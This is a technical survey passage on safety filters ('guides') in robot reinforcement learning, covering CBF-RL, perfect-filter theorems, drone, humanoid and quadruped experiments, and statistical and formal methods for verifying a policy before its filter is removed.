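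The policy trained with CBF-RL climbed up and down the hardest stairs, which had risers of 0.3 metres, while the comparison policy caught its feet on a riser and stumbled. The training rewards for stairs also included a foot-height target that depended on the stair ahead and a penalty for forces on the swinging foot. If the comparison policy lacked these, they may account for part of the difference.

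The robot demonstrations show that a policy trained in simulation can control a real humanoid without its guide. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of trials or failures, so the failure rate on the robot is unknown. A policy with the 7.3 per cent failure rate from the navigation task would still have a 47 per cent chance of completing ten demonstrations in a row.

The two tasks also differ in how much the robot gains from removing the guide. In the obstacle task, the robot already used a depth camera to locate obstacles, and the correction formula needs almost no computation. A guide could probably have run on the robot, although errors in the camera data and velocity estimate would have affected it.

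On the stairs, the robot could not see the terrain and relied on sensing its own joints and movements. In training, the guide could use the position of each riser from the simulator. The real robot did not have this information, so the guide could not have worked on it without extra sensors. This is a stronger reason to remove a guide than computing time.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, applied CBF-RL to a harder problem, keeping a Unitree G1 balanced while it carries heavy objects. Their barrier function uses the capture point, the place on the floor where the robot would have to support itself to come to a stop. In a simple pendulum model it is

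$$\xi=c+\frac{\dot c}{\sqrt{g/z}},$$

where $c$ is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, $\dot c$ its velocity, $z$ its height and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 0.7 metres high and moves forwards at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is about 13 centimetres ahead of it. The barrier function falls as this point, adjusted for the load, moves away from the feet and the places where they are about to land.

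The guide in this system is deliberately weak. It can change a proposed leg-joint movement by at most about 30 per cent, so it often cannot enforce its own condition. Dang and colleagues state that the theoretical guarantee does not cover this guide or the unguided policy.

One policy was trained with the barrier and one without it, and both ran unguided in simulation. With 10 kilograms on each arm, training with the barrier reduced the average error in sideways speed from 0.257 to 0.142 metres per second. After pushes, the greatest distance the capture point moved outside the area between the feet averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 25 centimetres for the policy trained without the barrier. The largest push that the robot survived from every direction rose from 110 to 130 newtons. However, when forces pulled at the wrists, the policy trained with the barrier followed movement commands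 less accurately.

The comparison used one trained policy of each kind and included no tests with the guide running, so it does not measure dependence on the guide. On the real robot, the team tested a third network that had learned to imitate both the policy trained with the barrier and another policy trained to hold large objects. This network completed 5 of 6 trials with a loaded cart and all 12 carrying trials. There was no matching network trained without the barrier, so these trials don't measure how much the barrier contributed.

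Gadipudi and colleagues provide a better test of where CBF-RL stops working, because they ran their own version with several kinds of robot. A single unguided robot that could set its velocity directly, a setup close to the favourable conditions of the navigation task, collided in at most 0.3 per cent of episodes. Teams of three such robots collided in 3 to 21 per cent. The robots in the previous section, which control their acceleration, did worse both alone and in teams.

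The penalty also worked poorly in crowded scenes. With three robots and four obstacles, the policies reached at most 13 per cent of their goals even with the guide on, so removing the guide did not cause the low success rate. The researchers explain that every route through the crowd passes close to something, and the penalty discourages all of them. Better tuning might help, since they tried three penalty weights with one training run each, and used soft actor-critic instead of PPO.

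Other recent work has again separated the two halves of CBF-RL. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) trains simulated vehicles for a busy intersection with a reward based on the barrier conditions and no guide. *BarrierFormer* (2026) uses CBF-RL as a comparison method but leaves its guide on during testing. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) further trains a working humanoid policy to work with a permanent guide, partly by giving the policy information about the constraints the guide enforces.

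## The case for leaving the guide on

Oh and colleagues advise engineers to train a policy with the most permissive guide available and to keep that guide on when the policy runs. They prove that, with a good enough guide, the policy can achieve as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails.

### The perfect guide

In their formulation, the machine must avoid a set of failure states with probability one, so the chance constraints of Pfrommer and colleagues would not be strict enough. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of these actions. A guide $\phi$ is perfect if, in every state of $\Omega^*$,

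$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every action } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every safe action } a.$$

The first condition prevents failures, and the second prevents unnecessary corrections. The replacement action doesn't have to be the safe action closest to the proposed one. For example, a guide may brake hard, provided it does so only when the proposed action could take the machine out of $\Omega^*$.

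Suppose the car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, and the guide acts every tenth of a second. The car needs 25 metres to stop. A perfect guide lets it hold its speed for two more steps, down to 26 metres, and then intervenes. A guide that uses the car's barrier function from the previous section, with $\alpha=1$, is also safe, but it isn't perfect because it would already make the car brake at 6 metres per second squared when it is 30 metres away.

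A perfect guide is useful only if disturbances are bounded. If wind gusts are normally distributed, a tiny fraction of them could crash a drone from any state. No state is then safe with probability one, so $\Omega^*$ is empty.

### Three results

Oh and colleagues treat the guide as part of the environment, which is one of the two arrangements that Markgraf and colleagues compared. In this filtered decision problem, an action $a$ earns the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$ and leads wherever the corrected action would lead. The theorem assumes that every training run starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the machine nor the guide changes over time. It has three parts:

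1. Every guided run stays in $\Omega^*$, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's guided return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from every state, then the policy and the guide together never fail, and their return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any never-failing policy could achieve.

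The first part follows directly from the definition of the guide. The second holds because the filtered problem is itself an ordinary learning problem, but the known convergence proofs cover simple methods, such as Q-learning with a table of values. Their other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold with the guide on. Neural networks can fail to learn with the guide on, as 4 of Kushwaha and Biron's 10 agents did before the researchers added a penalty.

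To prove the third part, let $V(s)$ be an estimate of the best return from each state. A standard update improves the estimate by looking one step ahead. In the filtered problem and in the original problem restricted to safe actions, the updates are

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big\}\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big\}.$$

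Across all actions $a$, $\phi(s,a)$ produces every safe action and no unsafe ones, so the two updates give the same value. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, repeating either update converges to a single answer, so the best returns in the two problems are equal. A policy used with the guide takes the same actions in the real problem as in the filtered one, so it earns the same return in both.

If the guide blocks some safe actions, the same argument applies to the smaller set of actions it allows, but the best achievable return may be lower. For example, the short-horizon guide held the car to 16 metres per second, so a policy trained behind it can never learn to drive faster.

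### How this fits with the removal theorem

The theorem's guarantee applies to the policy and the guide together, not to the policy alone. As in the cart example, safe and unsafe proposals can both achieve the highest return while the guide is on.

Pfrommer and colleagues' Theorem 3 doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a different objective. Let $R(\pi)$ be the guided return of a policy and $D(\pi)$ its average correction. Oh and colleagues maximize $R$, while Pfrommer and colleagues maximize $R-\beta D$. If $R^*$ is the best possible guided return, then

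$$R(\pi)-\beta D(\pi)\ \le\ R(\pi)\ \le\ R^*.$$

The best policy needs no corrections, so its corrected version takes the same actions and reaches $R^*$ on both objectives. Any other policy reaches $R^*$ on the penalized objective only if its guided return is $R^*$ and it needs no corrections. The penalty therefore leaves the best achievable return unchanged and only breaks the tie between safe and unsafe proposals, in favour of policies that don't need the guide.

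This argument requires a network that can represent the corrected policy. If the network can't, leaving the guide on has an advantage. In the earlier example, the network has to propose the same distance whether the cart starts 0.5 metres or 1 metre from the wall. With a permanent guide and no penalty, it can propose 1 metre every time, and the guide shortens the move when necessary so that the cart always stops exactly at the wall. Without a guide, the network can't safely propose more than 0.5 metres, so the cart stops half a metre short whenever it starts from the far position.

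The two theorems also use different definitions of safety. Without a guide, a policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution can't meet Oh and colleagues' standard in any state where some action is unsafe. Engineers who remove the guide have to either accept a small risk, as Pfrommer and colleagues do, or switch off random exploration.

### A simulated car with two guides

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe-learning tasks, using a car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target inside a square wall without touching any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned rewards for driving fast along a circle without crossing the walls around it.

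Neither of the two guides was perfect. Both used a backup policy and an estimate of danger that neural networks had learned over two million steps. The value-based guide relied on the estimate alone. The rollout-based guide simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and approved the action if the car reached a safe stop. If the simulation is accurate, this guide never approves an unsafe action, but it can reject a safe one when the backup policy fails to bring the car to a safe stop afterward.

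The team trained five agents per method, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Agents with the rollout-based guide had no violations in their combined 1.25 million steps. Agents with the value-based guide had some, but fewer than agents trained with soft actor-critic, whose episodes ended at a violation, or with constrained policy optimization (CPO). The guided agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of both comparison methods. On Circle, agents with the rollout-based guide learned fastest and earned clearly the highest return, probably because high speeds near a wall would have caused many crashes without the guide.

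These results support the claim that a guide need not hurt performance. However, the figure of zero violations covers only task training and excludes any violations while the guide was learning, which took 13 to 20 times as many steps. Oh and colleagues did not test the trained policies without their guides, so the experiment provides no evidence about removing the guide.

### Drones that fly with the guide on

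Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested removing the guide in simulation. They advise against it, even for agents trained with a correction penalty, because the safety guarantee disappears and performance may drop.

Their agents with a penalty weight of 10 were much less reliable without the guide. Their average score was 211 points with or without it, but removing it raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50. This could happen if, for example, 5 per cent of unguided flights failed almost completely and the rest scored about 222. An unguided drone can score higher because it can follow the parts of its path that lie outside the permitted area.

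Switching the guide on only after training also lowered agents' return, by between 8 and 22 points. Agents trained with the guide and a penalty weight of 1 had the best guided return, 214, but this was only 4 points more than the best among agents trained without it. Learning speed improved more. Agents that trained with the guide and started in safe states reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times faster than agents with ordinary training.

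The team then trained agents in simulation and flew each one on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, five times around a figure of eight with the guide on. The last column measures how abruptly the commands changed, so lower values mean smoother commands.

| Training | Return (maximum 375) | Abruptness of commands |
|---|---|---|
| No guide, no penalty | 264 | 237 |
| No guide, violation penalty | 312 | 144 |
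| Guide, correction weight 0.1 | 314 | 235 |
| Guide, correction weight 1 | 316 | 200 |
| Guide, correction weight 10 | 306 | 154 |

Training with a guide clearly beat training with neither a guide nor a penalty. Its advantage over training with a simple violation penalty was at most 1.4 per cent, and the agent that achieved it flew much less smoothly. On the real drone, then, including some safety signal in training mattered more than including the guide.

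### Robots that compete

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a policy should train with the guide it will use. Three of its authors also worked on the theorem above. Their method, S2C, trains four-legged Unitree Go2 robots to play a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's line first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

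S2C trains a guide against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The robots then learn the game with this guide correcting their actions, without being penalized for the corrections, and keep the guide on after training. Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem to games. If both players have perfect guides and neither can gain by changing its policy in the guided game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This guarantee protects a player only against opponents that also play safely.

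The team compared S2C with four methods trained without a guide, and tested the resulting policies with and without S2C's guide. Both robots had the same task in one game, and the other game had an attacker and a defender. Each cell shows the percentage of games won, followed by the percentage without a safety violation.

| Training | Same task, guide off | Same task, guide on | Attack and defence, guide off | Attack and defence, guide on |
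|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | – | 76.5 / 90.0 | – | 77.5 / 87.9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 / 84.2 | 51.3 / 87.6 | 68.1 / 69.7 | 46.0 / 69.1 |
| Violation penalty | 52.8 / 75.9 | 53.5 / 89.2 | 51.4 / 68.9 | 41.6 / 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 / 65.3 | 40.5 / 84.3 | 22.3 / 46.9 | 30.6 / 71.4 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 / 69.1 | 44.6 / 91.5 | 63.0 / 67.6 | 49.5 / 75.7 |

Adding the guide after training made play safer in seven of the eight comparisons, but in attack and defence it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these methods' policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the guide kept interrupting them, whereas S2C's policies had learned to "cooperate with the filter".

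S2C was also hard to exploit. Its most successful opponent in the tournament won only 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. The tournament included reckless opponents that the theorem doesn't cover.

But even with the guide on, S2C broke a safety rule in 10 to 12 per cent of games. Wu and colleagues didn't test its policies with the guide off. Those policies were trained without a penalty for unsafe proposals, so they may depend heavily on the guide.

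The team also tested real robots against a person, with ten rounds in each role. S2C scored a touchdown in seven rounds as attacker and defended successfully in seven as defender, with three safety violations in total. The best comparison method succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender, with six violations. With so few rounds, that difference could be due to chance, although the other three methods did much worse.

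### Oscillation and dead ends

A guide can keep a machine safe and still make it behave badly, for example through chattering, in which the policy and the guide repeatedly push the machine back and forth at a limit. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, explain that chattering can also cause safety violations. The safety guarantee depends on a measured bound on the model's errors, and rapid changes of command may produce larger errors than engineers measured.

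An ordinary predictive filter minimizes only the correction to the next action. Their version minimizes a weighted sum over the next $M$ actions,

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}0.85^{\,j}\,\lVert \pi(\hat x_j)-u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi(\hat x_j)$ is what the policy would propose at step $j$ of a simulated run and $u_j$ is the guide's planned action. The safety constraints stay the same, so the guarantee does too. The guide simply starts to correct earlier and more gently.

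On a real quadrotor, with $M=10$, this reduced the swings near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The largest correction fell by about a third, but the number of corrected steps rose from 76 to 194 out of 497. A smoother guide may intervene more often, so counting corrections can be misleading. This guide is also further from perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense, since it changes some actions that are still safe. In simulation, the extra planning increased the solving time by 7 per cent for $M=2$ and 60 per cent for $M=10$.

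Training with the guide is another remedy for chattering. If chattering lowers the return, the best guided policy avoids it. If the reward ignores chattering, jerky and smooth policies earn the same return, just as the cart's safe and unsafe proposals do. A correction penalty can break this tie too. In the later drone simulations, commands became steadily smoother as the penalty weight increased.

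A guide can also stop a machine permanently. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind a round obstacle and its controller steers straight towards the goal. When the robot reaches the obstacle, the guide removes the part of the robot's motion that points into the obstacle. At the point directly opposite the goal, that is all of its motion, so the robot stays there.

Whether the robot stays at the dead end depends on the controller. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 2 metres from the goal. If the controller pulls equally hard in all directions, the slightest sideways nudge sends the robot around the obstacle. If it corrects sideways errors more than three times as strongly as forward ones, it pulls the robot back to the dead end every time.

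In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tune the controller and the guide together to avoid this. In a simulation with five obstacles, the original pair had three dead ends that drew in nearby robots. After tuning, the remaining dead ends no longer did so, and every sampled run reached the goal. The method so far covers only simple linear controllers, and the guide remains part of the finished system.

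### Computing time, sensors and imperfect guides

The competing robots weaken the case for removing the guide to save computing time. They ran the guide and policy together on a small onboard computer, 50 times per second. The guide looks for a safe action in a fixed number of steps and uses a learned backup policy if it finds none. Guides that plan with a detailed model still take more computation.

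The problem of sensors is harder to answer. A perfect guide has access to the true state, and Wu and colleagues came close to this by tracking both the robot and its human opponent with external base stations. A robot outdoors has no such system. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, but a margin can't replace missing information, such as the position of a stair that the humanoid robot couldn't detect.

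Overcautious guides are a problem for both positions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* treats excessive caution as most harmful where rewards are high, so it gives its guide extra training in those situations. *FAITH* trains its guide and policy at the same time, and keeps old records of unsafe situations so that the guide doesn't forget them. Its policy has no safety term in its reward and adapts to the guide's interventions, as Oh and colleagues recommend. But their theorem assumes a fixed guide, so it doesn't apply while *FAITH*'s guide is still learning.

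### Where each position is stronger

The case for leaving the guide on is strongest when the task rewards behaviour at or beyond the limit, as the simulated figure of eight did. It is also strong when people or other robots can force the machine into situations it didn't meet in training, provided the guide can observe them.

Removing the guide makes more sense when it can't get the information it needs, as on the stairs, or when it would require constant communication between robots. Removal is also easier to justify when safe behaviour and high reward largely coincide, as with a pendulum that has to stay upright.

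Engineers who keep the guide on still have a reason to use the correction penalty, because a guide can fail during operation. In drone simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return with the guide on by only 1.6 per cent, and the policy performed far better when the guide was off.

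## Testing a policy before the guide is switched off

Before switching off the guide, an engineer needs evidence about the specific policy that will run without it. Results about the training method are not enough, because two policies trained the same way can behave differently.

The simplest test is to run the policy unguided in a simulator and count the failures. If a policy fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ clean runs:

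$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy has no failures in 3,000 runs, its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is 3 divided by the number of runs; for 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Gadipudi and colleagues' robot teams completed 1,800 episodes without a collision, so their collision rate, averaged over the policies and scenes in that test, is below about 0.17 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

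A low crash rate per run is less reassuring when the runs are short. Pfrommer and colleagues' simulated drone flew for at most five seconds at a time. An hour of flight contains 720 such periods, and if each carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk of a crash, the drone would have a 51 per cent chance of crashing within the hour.

### A controller that allows for copying errors

Counting crashes doesn't show how close the policy came to one. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) replaced a model predictive controller with a neural network and used no guide. Instead of counting crashes, they measured the network's errors and compared them with the largest error their design could tolerate.

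Their network learns by imitation, not by policy gradient. The method has four steps:

1. Design an MPC controller that keeps the machine within its limits even if every action is wrong by up to $\eta$.
2. Compute this controller's actions in a large number of states.
3. Train a network to reproduce them.
4. Simulate runs with the network in control, and check that its action stays within $\eta$ of the MPC action in every state it reaches.

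For the first step, the team tightened the limits along the plan using the same kind of formula as Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, but with a margin for the network's errors instead of the model's. If those errors never exceed $\eta$, the MPC controller's guarantee also holds for the network, however long it runs. Small disagreements can accumulate when a network imitates an ordinary expert, but they do no harm here because every plan leaves room for them.

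The test case was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, and one action, the flow of coolant. Both variables had to stay within 0.2 of their targets (in scaled units), and the reactor drifts away from the target without control. The coolant flow could range from 0 to 2, and the team set $\eta$ to 0.0051, so the network had to be accurate to about 0.25 per cent of that range. To allow for errors of this size, the controller tightened its limits by about 27 per cent at the end of its 180-step plan. An older tightening method would have allowed errors of at most $10^{-41}$, which would have made the learning problem intractable.

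The network had only 102 hidden neurons but learned from 1.6 million states on a fine grid. One MPC solution took 0.71 seconds on average, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network. Computing the training examples one after another with MPC would take about 315 hours. The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core PC.

### How many runs are enough

A simulated run passed if the network's error stayed within $\eta$ until the reactor came close to its target, where a simple controller with a known guarantee can take over. A run that failed this test may still have been safe, so the pass rate is a lower limit on the share of safe runs.

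The team used Hoeffding's inequality to get from the measured pass rate $\hat\mu$ to the true one, $\mu$. For $n$ independent runs and a margin $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a margin of one percentage point and 99 per cent confidence, this requires about 26,500 runs. But an engineer only needs to rule out that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. The one-sided version has no factor of 2, and it requires

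$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\times0.01^2}\approx 23{,}000.$$

Hertneck and colleagues simulated 34,980 runs, and 99.87 per cent of them passed. The margin of error for that many runs is 0.87 percentage points, so we can be 99 per cent confident that the network is safe in at least 99 per cent of runs from randomly chosen starting states.

The result is almost exactly the 99 per cent target, as expected from a procedure that adds runs until the test succeeds. Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality holds for a number of runs fixed in advance, and repeated checks give extra chances to pass by luck. This probably makes little difference here, because the inequality is very cautious when failures are rare. About 45 runs failed, and an exact binomial calculation would put the true failure rate below 0.2 per cent with the same confidence. If no run fails, 459 runs are enough to show a failure rate below 1 per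 cent. But 23,000 runs work for any failure rate, so engineers can choose that number before they start.

The same reasoning could work for a policy trained with a correction penalty, with the size of the guide's correction replacing the copying error. If the guide's plans tolerate an action error of $\eta$, and the guide would correct the policy's action by less than $\eta$ in every state of an unguided run, then that run satisfies the constraints. Pfrommer and colleagues did not design their guide to tolerate such errors, so engineers would first have to add that margin.

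### Larger machines

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, applied the method to a real KUKA robot arm. Their network had about 5 million parameters and 11 inputs, eight for the state of the arm and three for the target position. It was trained on 50 million examples. The reactor test had assumed an exact model, but here the tolerated error was divided into two parts, one for the network's error and one for the difference between the model and the real arm.

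The network was 200 times faster than the MPC controller, but it met its share of the error limit at only about 90 per cent of the sampled points. That is too few to guarantee whole runs, because a run of 20 steps would pass only 12 per cent of the time if the points were independent. The arm had no failures in the reported experiments, and Nubert and colleagues left the statistical guarantee to future work. The test remains practical for some smaller, fast machines. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) applies it to a power tool whose controller must act 1,000 times a second.

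Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* that a uniform error limit can be hard to achieve for large systems. They trained a network for a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. The network's 9.6 million training examples correspond to only about five grid points per variable. On its own, the network was safe in 84.8 per cent of runs, compared with 99.9 per cent for a network controlling a reactor with two state variables.

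One solution is to leave a check running. The network proposes a whole plan, and a program simulates it. The machine follows the new plan if it satisfies every limit and scores at least as well on the control objective as the rest of the previous plan. Otherwise, it continues with the previous plan. With this check, every run on both systems was safe. The simulation took 0.15 milliseconds per step on the quadcopter, while full optimization took more than a second.

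### Recording what the guide would have done

Engineers can also let the policy act while the guide monitors without intervening, and record every step on which the guide would have intervened. This record shows near misses as well as crashes. On a real machine, however, the test has all the risks of running without the guide. The machine doesn't need a fast onboard computer, because engineers can save the states and actions and run the guide on them afterwards.

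Leaving the guide on and counting its interventions is safer than testing the policy without it. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as an average over the states that the policy and guide visit together. A guided run with no interventions is identical to an unguided run, so 3,000 such runs without a failure are as good evidence as 3,000 unguided runs without a failure, and they involve less risk.

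The evidence that a policy is safe without its guide weakens quickly once the guide has to intervene. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, trained policies for four simulated systems, including a quadcopter and a robot arm, and tested them with a check much like that of Hose and colleagues. The check accepted between 97.2 and 99.1 per cent of the policies' proposals, but without it the policies broke constraints in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes. At a 97 per cent acceptance rate, the check rejects about three proposals in an episode of 100 steps, and any one of those rejections might have prevented a crash.

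Clement and colleagues also applied Hoeffding's inequality to 3,000 episodes per policy. For the robot arm, they showed with 95 per cent confidence that the average acceptance rate is at least 94.3 per cent. The guide was on during these episodes, so the result gives no useful upper limit on failures after the guide is removed.

The reason for each intervention matters too, as the two systems of Hose and colleagues show:

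| System | Steps on which the previous plan was used | Share of these with a broken state limit | Unsafe runs without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 48.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Quadcopter | 8.2% | 72.5% | 15.2% |

The check overruled the reactor's network six times as often, although that network was far safer without the guide. It rejected nearly all of those reactor plans only because they scored worse than the previous plan. A useful log must therefore record why the guide intervened and by how much.

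The cart in front of its wall is an example of what *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) calls the "filter-masking problem". The paper recommends counting violations both before and after the filter, and adding a stress test with the final safeguard off.

A guide may fail to intervene because its model is wrong, for example if the model uses the wrong braking force for a wet road. Engineers can look for such errors by comparing the state the guide predicted with the state the machine reached. If the difference exceeds the error the guide allows for, a lack of interventions is no longer evidence of safety.

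### Proofs for every starting state

Random tests can miss a rare failure, whereas formal verification covers every state in a chosen set. The report on *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which concerns only the network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, which also includes the machine it controls. Removing a guide calls for closed-loop verification, which can be used, for example, to prove that a car under the network's control keeps a safe distance for a certain time.

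The usual method is reachability analysis. A program starts with a set of states and calculates a set that contains every action the network could choose there. From this it calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process. If none of the sets of states overlaps the unsafe region, every run from the starting set is safe for as many steps as the program calculated.

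The calculated sets are usually too large, which can make the proof fail even when the policy is safe. Suppose the cart starts between 0.4 and 0.6 metres from the wall, and its policy always moves it half the remaining distance, so it can never hit the wall. The first move is between 0.2 and 0.3 metres. A crude calculation subtracts this range from the starting range without accounting for the fact that longer moves go with longer distances. It puts the new distance between 0.1 and 0.4 metres, when it is really between 0.2 and 0.3. After the second move, the calculated range is −0.1 to 0.35 metres, and the proof fails because the negative distances represent a crash that cannot happen.

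Such errors were a serious problem for early methods, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Better methods track how the action depends on the state, which would eliminate the cart's error. Established reachability programs such as CORA and JuliaReach now include algorithms for neural networks, and NNV 2.0 handles larger networks more accurately than its predecessor.

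Network size still severely limits verification. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes reachability analysis as practical for controllers with hundreds of neurons, but direct verification of planners with millions as intractable. For large planners, it proposes verifying a small additional controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path. Pfrommer and colleagues' drone policy, with 128 hidden neurons, is within that practical range for reachability analysis.

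The computation also grows very quickly with each added state variable. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this growth by working backwards as well as forwards. Nonlinear physics adds to the difficulty. The best programs for checking a network by itself scale well, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that closed-loop tools have not kept up. It proposes a branch-and-bound method, which divides a problem into smaller regions where the estimates are tighter.

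A barrier function can replace the step-by-step calculation and cover runs of any length if the policy's own action satisfies the barrier condition in every safe state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on checking such conditions with a verifier that scales much better than general-purpose solvers. This approach still requires finding a barrier function that works for the unguided policy.

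Imitation of an MPC controller offers another route. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace Hoeffding's inequality with a limit on the error between training states. Suppose the network's error is at most $\epsilon_D$ at each training state, and every other state lies within a distance $\delta$ of one. If the outputs of the controller and the network change by at most $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$ per unit of distance, then

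$$\text{error}\ \le\ \epsilon_D+(L_{\text{MPC}}+L_{\text{NN}})\,\delta.$$

For a reactor with four state variables, this gave $0.01+(3.15+3.5)\times0.0060\approx0.05$, the error their MPC controller could tolerate. Covering the state space this densely took 6.4 million training states. The largest error in 16,000 test steps was 58 times smaller than the limit, so the method is very cautious. The result is still not a complete proof, because the team estimated $L_{\text{MPC}}$ from 10,000 sampled states and the true maximum may be higher. The formula also requires the nearby training state to lie in a region where the controller's output changes smoothly.

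*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) had already used this idea to avoid a separate test after training. Neither version suits machines with many state variables. With ten grid points per variable, the reactor needs 10,000 training states, but a drone with 12 variables needs a trillion.

### Changes that void the result

All this evidence applies to a particular network under particular conditions:

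| Change | Sampled unguided runs | Log of interventions | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting states | Void | Void | Valid inside the proved set |
| Stronger disturbances | Void, unless the tolerated error covers them | Void | Valid up to the assumed size |
| Wear | Void once the machine no longer matches the simulator | Void, and the guide's model may be wrong too | Valid while model errors stay within the assumed limit |
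| Adversarial inputs | Void | Void | Valid only if the proof allowed for them |
| Further training | Void | Void | Void |

A failure rate from sampled runs is an average over the starting states in the test. If the operators later start every run in one tenth of the tested region, the rate could be ten times as high, because all the failures may lie in that tenth, so a limit of 0.1 per cent would rise to 1 per cent. An opponent who can choose the worst starting state or send false sensor readings can make a very rare failure happen every time.

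Clement and colleagues also tested the effect of sensor noise by adding errors of up to 10 milliradians (about half a degree) to the robot arm's joint angles, with similar errors in its speeds. The unguided policy still succeeded in about 91 per cent of episodes, as it had without noise. The MPC controller's success rate fell by 49 percentage points with a tenth as much noise. The policy was evidently robust to this noise, but the formal guarantee for the policy with its check does not cover noisy measurements.

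*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* proposes rechecking the controller after every change to the system, such as a different mass or braking force. Gradual wear from regular use is harder to notice than a deliberate change, so engineers also need to keep comparing the machine's motion with the model's predictions.

Further training changes the network, so engineers have to repeat the test with new runs. Repeating the test makes it more likely that a policy that fails too often will pass by luck. If engineers train five policies, all with failure rates just above 0.1 per cent, and test each with 3,000 runs, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 23 per cent. Testing each policy at 99 per cent confidence, which takes about 4,600 runs without a failure, brings this chance back below 5 per cent.
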